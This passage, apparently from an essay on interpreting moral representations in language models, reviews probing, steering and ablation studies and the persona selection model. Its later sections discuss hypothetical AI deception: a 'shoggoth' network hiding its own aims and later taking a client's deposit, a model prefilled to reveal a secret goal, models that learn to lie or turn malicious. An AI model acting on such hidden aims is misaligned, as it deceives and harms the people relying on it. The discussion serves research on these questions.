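| A thief lifts a wallet on a crowded tram (a proud pickpocket) | wrong | not wrong | avoids |
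| A family eats roast chicken on Sunday (a strict vegan) | not wrong | wrong | accepts |
| An agent covers a shortfall from a client's deposit (the Assistant) | wrong | wrong | accepts |
| A pharmacist tells a nurse the fatal dose of a painkiller (the pharmacist) | not wrong | not wrong | avoids |

The columns agree on the theft, the loan and the two parcels, so a probe fitted and tested on scenarios like these would be accurate on all three readings. Each column has a different pattern across the four scenarios from the tram onwards. A probe that tracks what most people say would match all four human verdicts there, while a probe that tracks the character, or one that tracks the system's choices, would match only two. A researcher could therefore fit the probe on scenarios where the columns agree and then test which column it matches on the other four.

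Labellers can fill in only the column for most people's judgments. The character's view is fairly easy to write down, but finding out what the system would choose requires watching it act, and a set of labelled sentences contains no actions. The deposit example also needs care, because a system can still hold a value when another aim outweighs it. Even a probe that tracked the system's choices perfectly would only be correlated with them.

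### Two studies of moral foundations

Two recent studies illustrate what such work finds. Both use Moral Foundations Theory, the psychological theory that human moral judgment draws on several partly separate concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, with liberty sometimes added.

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for the first five foundations in 14 models, seven base models and their post-trained versions. They started from published one-sentence vignettes, had another language model write more until each category had over 200, and asked human experts to review them. In one vignette, a woman mutters that a passenger's clothes look ridiculous. A further category, social norms, contained breaches of mere convention. To get a direction for care, the researchers averaged the activations on the care vignettes and subtracted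 the average on a comparison set. This is simpler than fitting a classifier, but it also gives a direction along which one can score any new text.

They then scored Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation and compared them with a social-norm baseline. In the base models, the gap between the two groups' scores ranged from 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations across 35 combinations of model and foundation. If both groups' scores have the same bell-shaped spread, a labelled post would outscore a baseline post about 55 times in 100 at the bottom of this range and about 69 times at the top, compared with 50 by chance. These figures come from the layer where the separation was greatest. Still, directions built from tidy vignettes carry over to untidy posts by strangers, which is a harder test than more vignettes.

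When the comparison set is social norms, both sides of the contrast consist of things people disapprove of, so the care direction only has to distinguish cruelty from bad manners. The direction therefore tracks the kind of offence, or perhaps just the topic, and the test does not show whether it separates right from wrong. Yu and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many more specific features, to examine what made up their directions. Some features close to the care direction responded to suffering and atrocities. But one of the authority features responded to company organisation charts, another to job titles such as "assistant professor", and the sample text for a sanctity feature was about how the body breaks down a drug.

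Yu and colleagues write in their introduction that understanding models' "moral compass" has become a priority. They contrast a model that has "genuinely internalized a structured moral framework" with one that only performs "moral mimicry", and in their conclusion they describe how "moral values are anchored in LLM latent space". The contrast leaves out the knowledge reading, on which a model has a rich and well-organised representation of other people's morality. Structured representations are equally consistent with that reading. Yu and colleagues report that steering along their directions changes the model's answers to questionnaires, but they acknowledge that they did not comprehensively measure effects that would matter in deployment, such as changes in what the model refuses to do.

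Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, fitted a separate probe for each of six moral foundations on small base models from the research institute Ai2. Each foundation had 40 pairs of sentences, one moral and one neutral, matched in length, structure and topic. Claude wrote candidate pairs from hand-written examples, and automated checks filtered them. Each probe was fitted on 32 pairs and tested on 8. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, all six probes reached 100 per cent accuracy at their best layer.

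This figure is the best of 16 layers, and a perfect score on 16 sentences is statistically compatible with a true accuracy of only 79 per cent, so Reblitz-Richardson asks readers to interpret it only as "easily decodable". Four of the probes were already perfect at the earliest layer, where the model has barely begun to combine words, so much of their accuracy there probably comes from vocabulary, despite a screen for keywords. The labels also distinguish moral text from neutral text, so the probe needs to detect only that a text raises a moral matter, not a judgment about it.

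A comparison in the same paper shows that a moral probe's accuracy is little evidence that the model holds values. Reblitz-Richardson fitted six more probes in the same way for non-moral concepts, including sentiment, tense and grammatical number, and all of them also reached 100 per cent. Detecting the past tense does not mean that the model favours it. The two sets of probes differed in their geometry. The cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are unrelated, averaged 0.26 among the moral directions and 0.013 among the others. The moral concepts therefore have something in common, but Reblitz-Richardson leaves open whether it is morality or just emotional charge, because the study lacked the control that would decide this.

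The paper presents this as a step from "moral detection" to "moral understanding", on the grounds that understanding requires structured representations. Even if it does, they may not be enough. For dilemmas, the paper goes further and describes an "understanding before choice" mode of representation. It found that about 12 per cent of a typical dilemma direction, at its best layer, lay within the plane of the two foundations in conflict, against about 4 per cent for unrelated pairs. The rest might represent the tension between the two concerns, but elsewhere the paper attributes much of it to the difference in style between short stories and plain statements. The model made no choices in this experiment, so the experiment can't show that understanding came before choice. The limitations section states more precisely that the probes identify where information is readable, not whether the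 model uses it when it writes. The paper also includes some tests of use, which it calls preliminary because they lack proper controls.

### Moral structure before assistant training

Both studies found moral structure in base models, and Reblitz-Richardson tracked it as it formed. In the smallest model, average probe accuracy rose from chance before training to 73 per cent after 1,000 steps and 97 per cent after 5,000, before any attempt to train the model to behave well. Yu and colleagues conclude that post-training alters moral structure but does not introduce it.

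This is expected if the structure helps to predict text. The structure isn't by itself evidence of good motivation, because it is already in the base model before developers turn that model into a considerate assistant or a malicious one. If it were evidence of good motivation in the considerate assistant, it would be equally good evidence in the malicious one, which needs to know what hurts people.

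Evidence about motivation has to come from what post-training did, so a sensible next step is to compare a base model with its post-trained version. Yu and colleagues compared them at the layer where the base model's separation was greatest. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, post-training increased the separation for care by 0.35 standard deviations. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, it reduced the separation for all five foundations, by between 0.09 and 0.34. Separation along one direction at one layer seems unlikely to measure how strongly a model holds its values. If it did, post-training would have weakened Qwen's commitment to all five foundations, which would be a strange result of training a helpful assistant.

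They also counted the layers at which a direction pointed the wrong way, so that posts labelled as moral scored below the baseline. In Llama-3.1-8B, this fell from 33 per cent of layers to 4 per cent after post-training. The representation had become more consistent, which might help the model to act on it, or might only help it to answer questions. A change in what the representation does would be stronger evidence that the model holds values. For example, the representation might follow whichever narrator is speaking in the base model, but after post-training also appear when the model is deciding what to do with a client's deposit, and make the model less likely to take the money. Neither study looked for such a change.

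### Reading indifference into weak structure

A negative result can also be overread. *Mechanistic Origin of Moral Indifference in Language Models* (Li, Teng and Wang, 2026) found weak moral structure in 23 models and concluded that language models have an "inherent state of moral indifference".

The researchers used about 251,000 judgments of everyday actions that members of the public had made for the Social-Chemistry-101 data set. They converted each judgment into ten numbers, one for the virtue and one for the vice under each of the five foundations. The size of each number is the severity of the judgment multiplied by a rating of how widely people agree with it, so the numbers partly measure public opinion. For example, a harmful action judged bad but not very bad (0.5), with a consensus of three out of four (0.75), gets 0.375 for harm. The researchers gave the models 16,315 of these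 actions, each followed by the unfinished phrase "is morally", and compared the activations with the ten numbers.

The results were poor in several respects. The average activations for opposite categories, such as care and harm, often pointed in similar directions, with cosines above 0.5 in many middle layers. An action's closeness to the typical examples of its category matched the human ratings only loosely. When the researchers clustered the activations without using the labels, the clusters matched the moral categories poorly. A linear probe for all ten numbers explained at most 26 per cent of their variance (an adjusted R² of 0.26, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct). Base models, assistants and models built to filter unsafe content gave similar results.

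These measurements are less damning than they seem, because two averages can point in nearly the same direction and still be easy to tell apart. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but the sign of the second number separates them perfectly. Care and harm both concern people's welfare, which could easily give their averages a large shared component like the 10.

The figure of 26 per cent has its own problems. Li and colleagues kept only actions with a single annotator, and individual opinions vary in ways that no representation could predict, so even a model that represented majority opinion perfectly would score below 100 per cent. They also adjusted R² downwards for the length of the activation vector. That correction is meant for the data used in fitting, and on held-out data it only lowers the scores of models with longer vectors. Even if all 16,315 actions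 had served as test items, an R² of 0.50 would have become 0.33 for a model with 4,096 numbers per vector. In the final layers of one large model the score fell as low as −50,000. This looks like a failed regression, because a probe that always gave the average answer would have scored about zero before the adjustment. The researchers instead interpret it, roughly, as the model having discarded its moral knowledge.

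Yu and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B represents morality much as people do, while Li and colleagues found the same model indifferent, but their numbers don't conflict. With two groups of equal size, a separation of 0.71 standard deviations means that group membership explains about 11 per cent of the variance in scores, which is less than the 26 per cent that led Li and colleagues to speak of indifference. The tasks are too different for this to be more than a rough comparison, but it suggests that the researchers' descriptions depend on what they hoped to find as well as on the size of the effect. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) reports the same peak of 0.26 for the same model and describes the moral dimensions as "only weakly linearly recoverable", which is about right.

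"Indifference" is also the wrong word because it describes a lack of motivation, whereas the study measured information. Someone with a crude grasp of ethics may still care about it a great deal, and Bensinger's genie was indifferent to human wishes it fully understood. A complete absence of information about harm would matter, because a system without any could hardly be averse to harm. But if a linear probe recovers part of that information, at least some of it is present.

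To support their conclusion, Li and colleagues adjusted moral features in one model, Qwen3-8B, to match the human ratings more closely, and added the result to its activations. Another language model then compared the altered and original models' answers to 1,000 adversarial prompts, and chose the altered model's in up to 75.4 per cent of cases. The researchers say this establishes that models' vulnerabilities are rooted in moral indifference. But the improvement doesn't show that indifference caused the vulnerabilities, just as relief from a painkiller doesn't show that a lack of painkillers caused the headache. The original model's answers also received a perfect score on 908 of the 1,000 prompts, which would be surprising if it were morally indifferent.

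### The precedent of truth probes

Researchers met a similar problem when they tried to build lie detectors for language models. They fitted probes on true and false statements, hoping to read off what a model believes regardless of what it says. Levinstein and Herrmann (2025) tested two such methods in *Still no lie detector for language models* and found that both failed to generalise in very basic ways.

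A shorter version, *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, describes the experiments. Azaria and Mitchell had earlier written 6,084 statements on six subjects, such as animals, cities and inventions. They fitted probes on five subjects and tested them on the sixth. This seems a fair check that a probe has found truth in general, and accuracy was fairly high. Levinstein and Herrmann got similar results with another model, LLaMA 30B. Then they negated some of the statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Five of the six probes tested on these did worse than chance. A probe unaffected by the word "doesn't" would make this kind of error, because it would score both sentences as true. Adding 550 negated statements to the fitting data helped surprisingly little.

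The same test is easy to run on a moral probe. If the probe labels "Dana did not take forty pounds from his coat" as wrong, it is probably detecting the topic of theft rather than wrongness.

Levinstein and Herrmann share Friedman and Duede's worry that a probe for truth may instead have found what is widely believed. They add that a probe learns to predict its labels, so if some labels are wrong because most people are wrong, a probe that tracks common belief would score better than one that tracks truth.

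The worry that a probe detects only what people would say is more serious for moral probes than for truth probes. A researcher can test a truth probe on statements that the evidence supports but most people disbelieve, and see whether its output matches the evidence or popular opinion. Moral labels don't allow this test because they record what people judge. To label an act as wrong when nearly everyone approves of it, the researcher would have to take a side in a moral dispute, and the result still wouldn't show what the system values.

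Probing without labels does not solve the problem either. The other method that Levinstein and Herrmann tested looks for any direction that is consistent, meaning that the probabilities it gives a statement and its negation add up to one. Its accuracy was between 50 and 57 per cent, where 50 is the lowest possible. They point out that consistency would not have isolated truth even if the method had worked better, because the probabilities of "most people believe this" and "it is not the case that most people believe this" also add up to one. The same is true of "most people condemn this" and its negation, so a perfectly consistent direction could still represent public opinion.

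### Why good results get overread

Probe results are overread partly because of the words used to describe them. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan, whom Levinstein and Herrmann quote, accepts that a language model "encodes", "stores" or "contains" knowledge in the sense that an encyclopedia does, but says that "Wikipedia knew where Burundi was" would only be a figure of speech. Levinstein and Herrmann think he is too quick to deny that models have beliefs, since keeping track of what is true may be a good way to predict text. But his point about the verbs applies well to values, because an encyclopedia of ethics can contain many values without holding any of them. "The model has a concept of harm" and "the model has a value against harm" use the same verb for different claims, and "the model encodes harm" could mean either. A reader who accepts that a model has a concept of harm may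 therefore conclude that it has a value against harm, although the researcher never argued for that.

Accuracy, the figure usually reported, measures how well the activations predict the labels. Where all three readings predict the same labels, higher accuracy does not favour one over the others. Yu and colleagues kept only the Reddit posts with a single label that the annotators were confident about. This is good practice for checking a direction, but researchers who choose scenarios of right and wrong this way discard the cases on which people and characters are most likely to disagree. Testing a few dozen such cases would give more evidence about which reading is correct than testing another thousand clear ones.

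Researchers also tend to compare a probe with chance, which doesn't rule out the more plausible alternative explanations for its success. Reblitz-Richardson's non-moral probes are a better comparison because they test whether any set of concepts would show the same geometry. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) lists other alternative explanations. When a component of a model affects how it completes "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", the component might be responding to moral content, to any kind of judgment (including those about manners or prudence), or just to the word "morally". Li and colleagues ended each of their prompts with the same word. Researchers can quickly list such alternatives before fitting a probe and use the list to identify which scenarios the test set still needs.

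## Testing whether the representation affects moral verdicts

Even if a probe passes all these comparisons, the model may not use what the probe has found. In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) recorded which neurons an analysis tool picked out while the model answered 54 moral prompts. About 5 per cent of those neurons had descriptions related to ethics. The researchers point out that a few neurons can have a large effect and that a neuron the tool ranks highly may have none, so this percentage doesn't measure how much ethics affects the answers. Measuring that requires an intervention.

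### Copying, removing and adding

One way to intervene is activation patching, which means copying activations from one prompt to another. A researcher might compare the sentences "Dana stole forty pounds, which was" and "Dana earned forty pounds, which was". The model's verdict is scored as the probability it gives to next words like "right" and "good", minus the probability it gives to words like "wrong" and "bad". The score might be −0.5 for stealing and 0.3 for earning. The researcher then runs the model on the stealing sentence again, but replaces the output of one component with its output on the earning sentence. The component is often an attention head, a part of a layer that brings information from earlier words to the current one. If the score rises to −0.42, copying that output has closed a tenth of the gap.

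Copying shows the combined effect of all the differences between the two sentences, and "stole" differs from "earned" in tone and legality as well as morality. The researcher therefore also needs pairs of the same form that differ in something other than morality, such as good manners.

Ablation tests whether a model needs a component or direction by removing it. Researchers often replace a component's output with its average over many prompts, so that later layers still receive roughly their usual kind of input. Removing any part of a network can do some damage, so researchers should compare the effect with that of removing something chosen at random. Reblitz-Richardson removed the direction for one moral foundation at a time from a 7-billion-parameter model. This harmed the model's continuations about that foundation more than those about the other five, and the difference grew from 0.12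 at layer 4 to 0.32 at layer 14. But the test included no random direction, so, as Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges, disturbing any stable direction might have had a similar effect.

Steering needs the same comparison, and its strength also matters because strong enough steering can disrupt everything the model does. *Echoes of Deeds* (2026) measures the typical length of the activation vectors on neutral prompts and sets the strength as a fraction of that length, so a setting of 0.10 adds a vector a tenth as long. Raw strengths can be misleading when compared across models. In *Rule vs. Consequence*, Shi (2026) used a strength of 60 in a Qwen model and 2 in a Llama model, which were equally large relative to each model's activations.

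Shi's study also tested random directions for comparison. The main direction separated questions that cite a social rule from questions about an act's effects, and Shi added it while Qwen2.5-7B judged whether acts were acceptable. At a strength of 40, it moved the log-odds of "acceptable" by 1.72 on average, while two random directions moved them by 0.78 and 0.64. So the direction has an effect of its own, but the random directions produced about two-fifths as much on average.

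The score can change without changing the model's answer. If the model gives "acceptable" a probability of 1 per cent, adding 2 to the log-odds raises it to only about 7 per cent. At a strength of 60, Shi's direction shifted the score by an average of 0.6 to 2.9, depending on the kind of question, but the model's agreement with the human labels rose only from 61.3 to 65.0 per cent. Shi describes the finding as sensitivity to styles of moral reasoning and declines to call it internalised normative reasoning.

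### Heads that looked moral

*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, by Davide Liga, Liuwen Yu and Matteo Magnini, combines most of these controls. It covers seven base models and the post-trained version of each, from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers began with 73 pairs of moral prompts ending in "is morally". In each model they selected the ten attention heads that looked most specific to morality, because copying their output changed the answer much more on these pairs than on pairs about topics like the weather.

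The researchers wrote new pairs to test whether these heads respond to moral content, to judgment in general or only to the word "morally". Five people who did not know the purpose of the study rated 242 of them, and the researchers kept the 227 that at least four of the five understood as intended. There were 80 moral pairs, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. In another 107, one version was better by some other norm: prudence (inspecting or forgetting the tent before a camping trip), manners (greeting or avoiding the host at a party), taste or evidence. The remaining 40 described things, such as a harvest after steady rain or severe drought, without judging anyone's conduct.

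Each phrase appeared twice, followed once by "is morally" and once by "is" alone. Models seldom continue a bare "is" with an evaluation, so two example sentences came first, one describing a sunny day at the beach as good and the other a flat tyre as bad. The researchers wrote down their hypotheses, and how they would interpret each possible result, before running any model on the new pairs.

Comparing the heads' raw effects would have been misleading. In the smallest Llama model, 442 of the 512 heads had a significantly larger effect on the original moral pairs than on the control pairs, which would make almost the whole model moral. The reason is that nearly every head has larger effects on prompts of that form. The researchers therefore divided each head's effect on a pair by the total for all heads on the same pair:

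share of head h = |effect of h| / sum of |effects| of all heads

A head might have an effect of 0.06 out of a total of 0.60 on a moral pair, and 0.03 out of 0.30 on a pair about manners. Its raw effect is then twice as large on the moral pair, but its share of the total is 10 per cent on both.

Measured in this way, the ten heads were no more important for moral judgments than for others. The ratio of their share on moral pairs to their share on pairs about other norms was 1.00 with the word "morally" (97.5 per cent confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07) and 0.90 without it (0.84 to 0.96). The researchers had decided beforehand to treat any ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 as no meaningful difference.

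The models do rely on these heads, though. The table shows how much of a model's preference for the better version disappeared when Liga and colleagues replaced the ten heads' output with its average. The figures are median percentages over the 14 models.

| Prompt | Moral pairs | Other norms | Ten random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples, then the phrase and "is morally" | 23 | 28 | about 1 |
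| Examples, then the phrase and "is" | 18 | 21 | about 1 |
| The phrase and "is", with nothing before it | 24 | 22 | 3 |
| A choice between "Option A" and "Option B" | 24 | 21 | 5 (moral), 7 (other) |

The researchers also tried 400 scenarios from ETHICS, a set of moral judgments that other researchers had collected. The models lost 37 to 39 per cent of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios, compared with 1 to 3 per cent with ten random heads. This is a large effect for ten heads, but more than 60 per cent of the difference remained, so other parts of the model must contribute too.

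Choosing between two options is the test closest to conduct, because neither the prompt nor the answer contains an evaluative word. Its results are also the least consistent. On moral pairs, removing the ten heads reduced the preference more than removing any random set of heads in only 6 of the 14 models, and it increased the preference in two post-trained models.

The features from sparse autoencoders had even less to do with moral content. Liga and colleagues found features that separated moral prompts from neutral ones, but most of these responded to the word "morally". They were almost as active on a nonsensical prompt that applied "morally" to a harvest as on a prompt about mocking a child. Across 14 sets of features, the response to such descriptive phrases was between 70 and 99 per cent of the response to moral ones. When the researchers removed "morally" from the moral prompts, the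 features' activity fell to between 1 and 33 per cent of what it had been. A researcher whose prompts all ended in that word could easily have mistaken these features for the model's moral concepts.

### What a general evaluation circuit implies

The ten heads are not even specific to norms. Liga and colleagues wrote further pairs about luck, such as winning or losing a raffle at a village fair. Without "morally" in the prompt, the heads had the same share on these pairs as on the pairs about prudence, manners, taste and evidence. They also computed a direction from pairs about those four norms. Adding it made all 14 models evaluate moral, non-moral and descriptive phrases more favourably. Losing a raffle isn't wrong or rude, so these phrases seem to share only that something in them is good or bad by some standard.

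The same ablation also weakens the model's preference for inspecting the tent, so it would be a mistake to call these heads the model's moral values or to say that ablating them removes its conscience. This does not show that the model has no moral values. Some psychologists think human moral judgment is one use of a general capacity for evaluation, and people who judge both theft and bad manners with that capacity may still refuse to steal. A general evaluation circuit could play a part in holding a value if it also affected what the model does. But the model has no stake in the raffle or the harvest, so a negative evaluation from this circuit need not mean that anything counts against an option for the model itself.

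The models still distinguish moral matters from other kinds. When completing "is a matter of", they gave the highest probability on 81 to 92 per cent of the prompts to the standard the raters had chosen. A classifier could also identify the standard from the output of the ten heads in 83 per cent of cases, but it did just as well with ten random heads. In eight of the models, the researchers removed a direction that carries this information. In seven of them, this reduced the preference on moral pairs by 2 to 11 per cent and affected the other pairs less or not at all. The verdicts therefore depend to a small extent on something specific to morality.

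In *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) fitted probes on scenarios from five ethical frameworks and tested each probe on the other frameworks. A probe for commonsense morality did little better than chance on scenarios about justice, and the researchers concluded that models do not reduce ethics to one scale from good to bad. They later found that their probes depended partly on the benchmark's wording. Even if the distinctions between frameworks are real, models could still use a shared circuit to evaluate scenarios, because a model can represent a distinction that has little effect on its verdicts.

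### When moral information distorts grammar

Moral information can also affect a model's answers to questions that aren't about morality. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) took 17 sentences about acts ranging from very good to very bad and made four versions of each, with increasingly poor grammar. The correlation between ratings of the grammar and ratings of the acts was 0.05 for people and 0.46 for Qwen2.5-7B. On a scale from −10 to 10, the model rated the grammar of a perfectly grammatical sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop at −3.77. It rated the grammar of one about paying for clean water in drought-stricken villages at 9.29.

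The researchers computed a moral direction by subtracting the average activations on 48 bad deeds from those on 48 good ones. Ordinary ablation gave unreliable results, so they doubled it, replacing each activation x with x − 2(u·x)u, where u is the unit vector along the moral direction. This reverses the component of x along u instead of removing it. Doing this in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-7B lowered the correlation between the model's moral ratings and people's from 0.92 to 0.68. The model's grammar ratings moved closer to people's. Its estimates of what objects were worth, which had also depended on the deeds in the same sentence, moved closer to real prices, with the correlation rising from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. Its ratings of unrelated things, such as the sizes of animals, did not change consistently.

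This experiment has a selective effect and a sensible control, as causal evidence should. But Qwen's ratings mix up two senses of "good", partly because of the moral direction, and this doesn't mean that Qwen holds a value linking immorality to bad writing. A causal effect on a rating shows that moral information reached the rating, which can happen by mistake.

The correlation of 0.68 suggests that the model had other information to use when rating the acts. If it had relied on the direction alone, reversing the direction should have made good deeds score as bad and turned the correlation negative. Morality did not affect the grammar ratings of the closed models that Cho and colleagues tested, though it did affect price estimates in some of them, including GPT-5.4 nano.

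### Steering towards courage or patriotism

Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *BACH-V*, steered models with directions for values themselves. They fitted probes for ten values, including integrity, courage, patriotism and rest, in six open models. The labels were GPT-4o's scores for how strongly each word in a text related to the value. Adding a value's direction made the models more likely to say that a story was related to that value and, in everyday dilemmas, to choose the option that expressed it.

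In one dilemma, a friend from a country that has tense relations with yours wants to talk politics over dinner. Llama3-8B normally chose to discuss the conflict while acknowledging both sides. With the patriotism direction added, it chose to move the conversation to common ground and emphasise its own nation's good points.

Steering did not change the models' answers about whether an abstract description of a value was related to that value. Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract values may act as stable anchors in the model. They also consider the simpler explanation that the answers were already close to a firm yes or no. Their other two tests excluded stories with very one-sided answers. As with Shi's log-odds, steering that would settle an uncertain answer has little effect on a probability near 0 or 1, so the result is weak evidence for anchors.

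Steering may change the model's answers about stories only by making a concept more prominent, without making the model value it more. One story states that a scientist sticks to a ridiculed theory out of ego, not courage. Qwen3-8B normally answered that this was unrelated to courage. With the courage direction added, it answered that the story was related because it mentions courage as a contrast to ego.

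The dilemmas are better evidence about values, but the models answered "What would you do?" by naming an option, and their answers are not always clear. In an example about a free dessert, Llama3-8B gave the letter for accepting it but the wording for declining it. Even a clear answer shows only what the model says it would do, which is closer to a verdict than to conduct, as with the offenders' answers to trolley dilemmas.

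### Predicting a jury

Suppose a law firm pays a consultant to predict how juries will decide. She knows that jurors are hard on people who steal from the old and more lenient with people who steal food. If she forgot this, her predictions would get worse, and if someone convinced her that a particular jury was unusually strict, she would predict more convictions. A scientist who could intervene on her brain would find a state that varies with wrongdoing, that she needs for her predictions, and that can change them when altered. She might still have no objection to theft, and she could use the same knowledge to plan a theft that a jury would treat leniently.

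A language model could produce all the results above in the way the consultant does. Ending a prompt with "is morally" is close to asking the model what people would write next. Liga and colleagues also gave their post-trained models plain text to complete rather than a conversation, so their results don't show what those models would say as the Assistant. The results also fit the character reading, because someone writing a magistrate's lines needs to represent the magistrate's opinions. Gilg and colleagues' steering across personas is a different kind of evidence, because it changed which task a model took on.

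Unlike probing, these experiments show that the model uses the representation when it answers, rather than merely containing the information. But the knowledge reading also predicts this for any model that answers moral questions well. That reading is therefore also consistent with the steering by Yu and colleagues, which changed models' answers to moral questionnaires.

Even when a model represents a request it has received as harmful, it may not have decided to refuse. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found that models can represent a request as harmful separately from declining it.

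The best reply to the jury argument is that for an adviser, giving verdicts is a kind of conduct. A model that answers an ethics helpline, or decides which posts a website removes, acts by judging. If Dana asks the model whether she may take forty pounds from her colleague's coat, its answer may decide whether he keeps the money. A state that changes the answer therefore changes what the system does in its job, which is the first requirement for being a value. The people running the website may not even care whether the state is a value or just accurate knowledge of what people condemn, as long as the verdicts are good.

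This reply describes the job correctly, but predicting is also the consultant's job, and doing it doesn't make her an opponent of theft. At most, it shows that she wants to predict well. An adviser with a value of its own should stick to its verdict even when it has a reason to give a different one, such as a user who plainly wants permission or an owner who profits from lenient answers. Liga, Cho, Zhang and their colleagues asked for judgments in settings that gave no such reason.

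Users also ask models for more than moral verdicts. After the model has told Dana not to take the money, she may ask it to write a message to her colleague suggesting that he must have lost the money. The state that produced "wrong" may not affect whether the model writes the message, because models do not always act in line with their verdicts.

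## Telling a character's values from the system's own

The message Dana wants has to sound like her. To write it well, a model must track both what most people think about taking forty pounds from a coat and how Dana feels about having done it, which may be only mild embarrassment. If researchers find an internal state that favours the lie while the model writes the message, that state could belong to Dana, to the Assistant that agreed to help her, or to a system that would favour the same lie whoever was speaking.

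### Why predicting text takes other people's values

Suppose two women in a novel each find a wallet on a tram. Earlier, one walked back to a shop to return extra change, and the other cheated her brother at cards. A reader expects them to act differently, although society's opinion about keeping a found wallet is the same in both cases. A base model that represented only that opinion would make the same prediction for both women and do badly on at least one. A base model predicts better if it estimates what each woman cares about from what she has done so far.

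As Marks and colleagues point out, the same goes for speeches and arguments on web forums, so it helps a base model to represent many people's values, including values that contradict each other. Its training text also contains far more characters than it could plausibly represent with separate mechanisms. A single mechanism for "what the current speaker favours", with the context supplying the contents, would take less capacity. If models work like that, a direction that seems to represent the Assistant's values could represent the values of whoever is speaking.

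### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, describe a "persona selection model" in which a base model learns to simulate a wide range of characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, chatbot users mostly interact with that character, and its traits are the best guide to what the chatbot will do. They say the idea is not new. It allows us to talk about the Assistant's beliefs and values much as we talk about Hamlet's, without implying that the underlying network has any.

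Part of the evidence is that models often generalize beyond what their training examples show. A model trained to use archaic names for birds may also state that the United States has 38 states, as if the Assistant lived in the nineteenth century. Other researchers trained a model on many rewordings of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to answer as Pangolin, it wrote in German, though it had never seen an example of Pangolin doing so. Both results make sense if training changes the model's picture of who the Assistant is. Marks and colleagues give the same explanation for why training a model to write insecure code can make it malicious in general.

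Some of the evidence comes from what assistants say about themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explains the human taste for sugar by talking about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". When researchers started a response for Claude Opus 4 with a line about not revealing its secret goal, the model continued that the goal was to make paperclips, which writing about AI often gives as the aim of dangerous machines. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged that goal. More likely, the model gave the Assistant a secret typical of AIs in stories. An assessor should keep this in mind whether a model claims to have bad values or good ones.

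Evidence from inside models bears on whether the Assistant reuses representations of other characters. Christina Lu and colleagues found a direction, called the Assistant Axis, with the Assistant at one end, close to helpful professionals. Steering models away from that end appears to make them stop identifying as AI assistants. The same axis exists in the corresponding base models, which have not yet been trained to be the Assistant. The researchers also found that some conversations, such as emotional ones, move a model away from the Assistant's end even when nobody has asked it to play a part.

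Marks and colleagues acknowledge that representations inherited from the base model may be easier to interpret than new ones, so researchers may notice them more often. Their account is also so flexible that almost no single mistake could count against it. For example, models have claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, a strange mistake for a character who is good at mathematics. Marks and colleagues suggest, reasonably, that the Assistant is meant to be competent but the model portrays it badly, as a novelist who knows little chemistry may give a chemist the wrong lines.

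### What might lie behind the Assistant

Marks and colleagues leave open whether someone who fully understood the Assistant could still be surprised by the system. The answer determines what "the model's own values" could refer to. Suppose the payments agent's Assistant sincerely disapproves of drawing on a client's deposit.

On the operating system view, the network has no aims of its own and runs the Assistant roughly as a simulator runs a simulated person. "The model's own values" then refers either to nothing or to the Assistant's values, and the bank should mainly worry that the network will start running a different character.

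The opposite view compares the network to a shoggoth, a tentacled alien creature, wearing the Assistant as a mask. On this view, the network is an agent that plays the Assistant because doing so serves its aims, which may make no sense to us. Those aims are its own values, and the Assistant's disapproval of theft reveals little about them. Such an agent could leave deposits alone for years and then take one when playing the Assistant stopped being useful.

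On intermediate views, the network has only a simple mechanism for choosing which character to run. If post-training rewarded long conversations, this mechanism might learn to change character whenever a user seemed bored, and the system would pursue engagement even though none of its characters wanted it. In another example, developers train a model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play a liar, or it could learn to switch from Alice, who knows about the Games, to Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020 and who truthfully says he doesn't know. A probe for dishonesty might well detect no dishonesty when Bob speaks. On this view, any values the model itself has are whatever the switching favours, so one would have to look for them in the pattern of switches.

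Marks and colleagues also consider that the network may be writing a story about the Assistant. If the story resembled *Breaking Bad*, in which a decent man becomes corrupt, the Assistant's objection to taking the deposit would be genuine, with no other agent hidden behind it, but it might not last.

They describe an experiment that bears on these views without deciding between them. In a user's message, they said that a coin toss would determine the Assistant's task. On heads, it would answer a question about the probability of rolling a seven with two dice, one of the tasks Claude Sonnet 4.5 likes most, and on tails, it would write a script for poisoning a city's water supply. They then had the model continue the user's announcement of the result. It wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. The effect held over 50 versions, half of which assigned the preferred task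 to tails. The base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal chances.

The model was writing the user's words here, and the user had no control over the coin, so the Assistant's preferences affected text outside the Assistant's own lines. On the shoggoth view, the network itself has acquired those preferences. A defender of the operating system view can say that the Assistant's traits have spread to everything the network writes, and someone who thinks in terms of stories can say that the network has learned to predict that events will go the Assistant's way. It also counts against a strong shoggoth view that post-trained models mostly continue text as base models do outside the chat format. Given a request for a poem about cats without that formatting, Claude Opus 4.6 treated it as part of a computer file and completed the file.

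An assessor may be able to learn something from where a preference appears without settling whether it belongs to the character or the system. An aversion that also appears when the model is writing a user's words is closer to being stable across roles than one that appears only in the Assistant's replies. But how a model predicts a coin flip is still weak evidence of whether it would leave a client's money alone.

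### Preferences that follow the character

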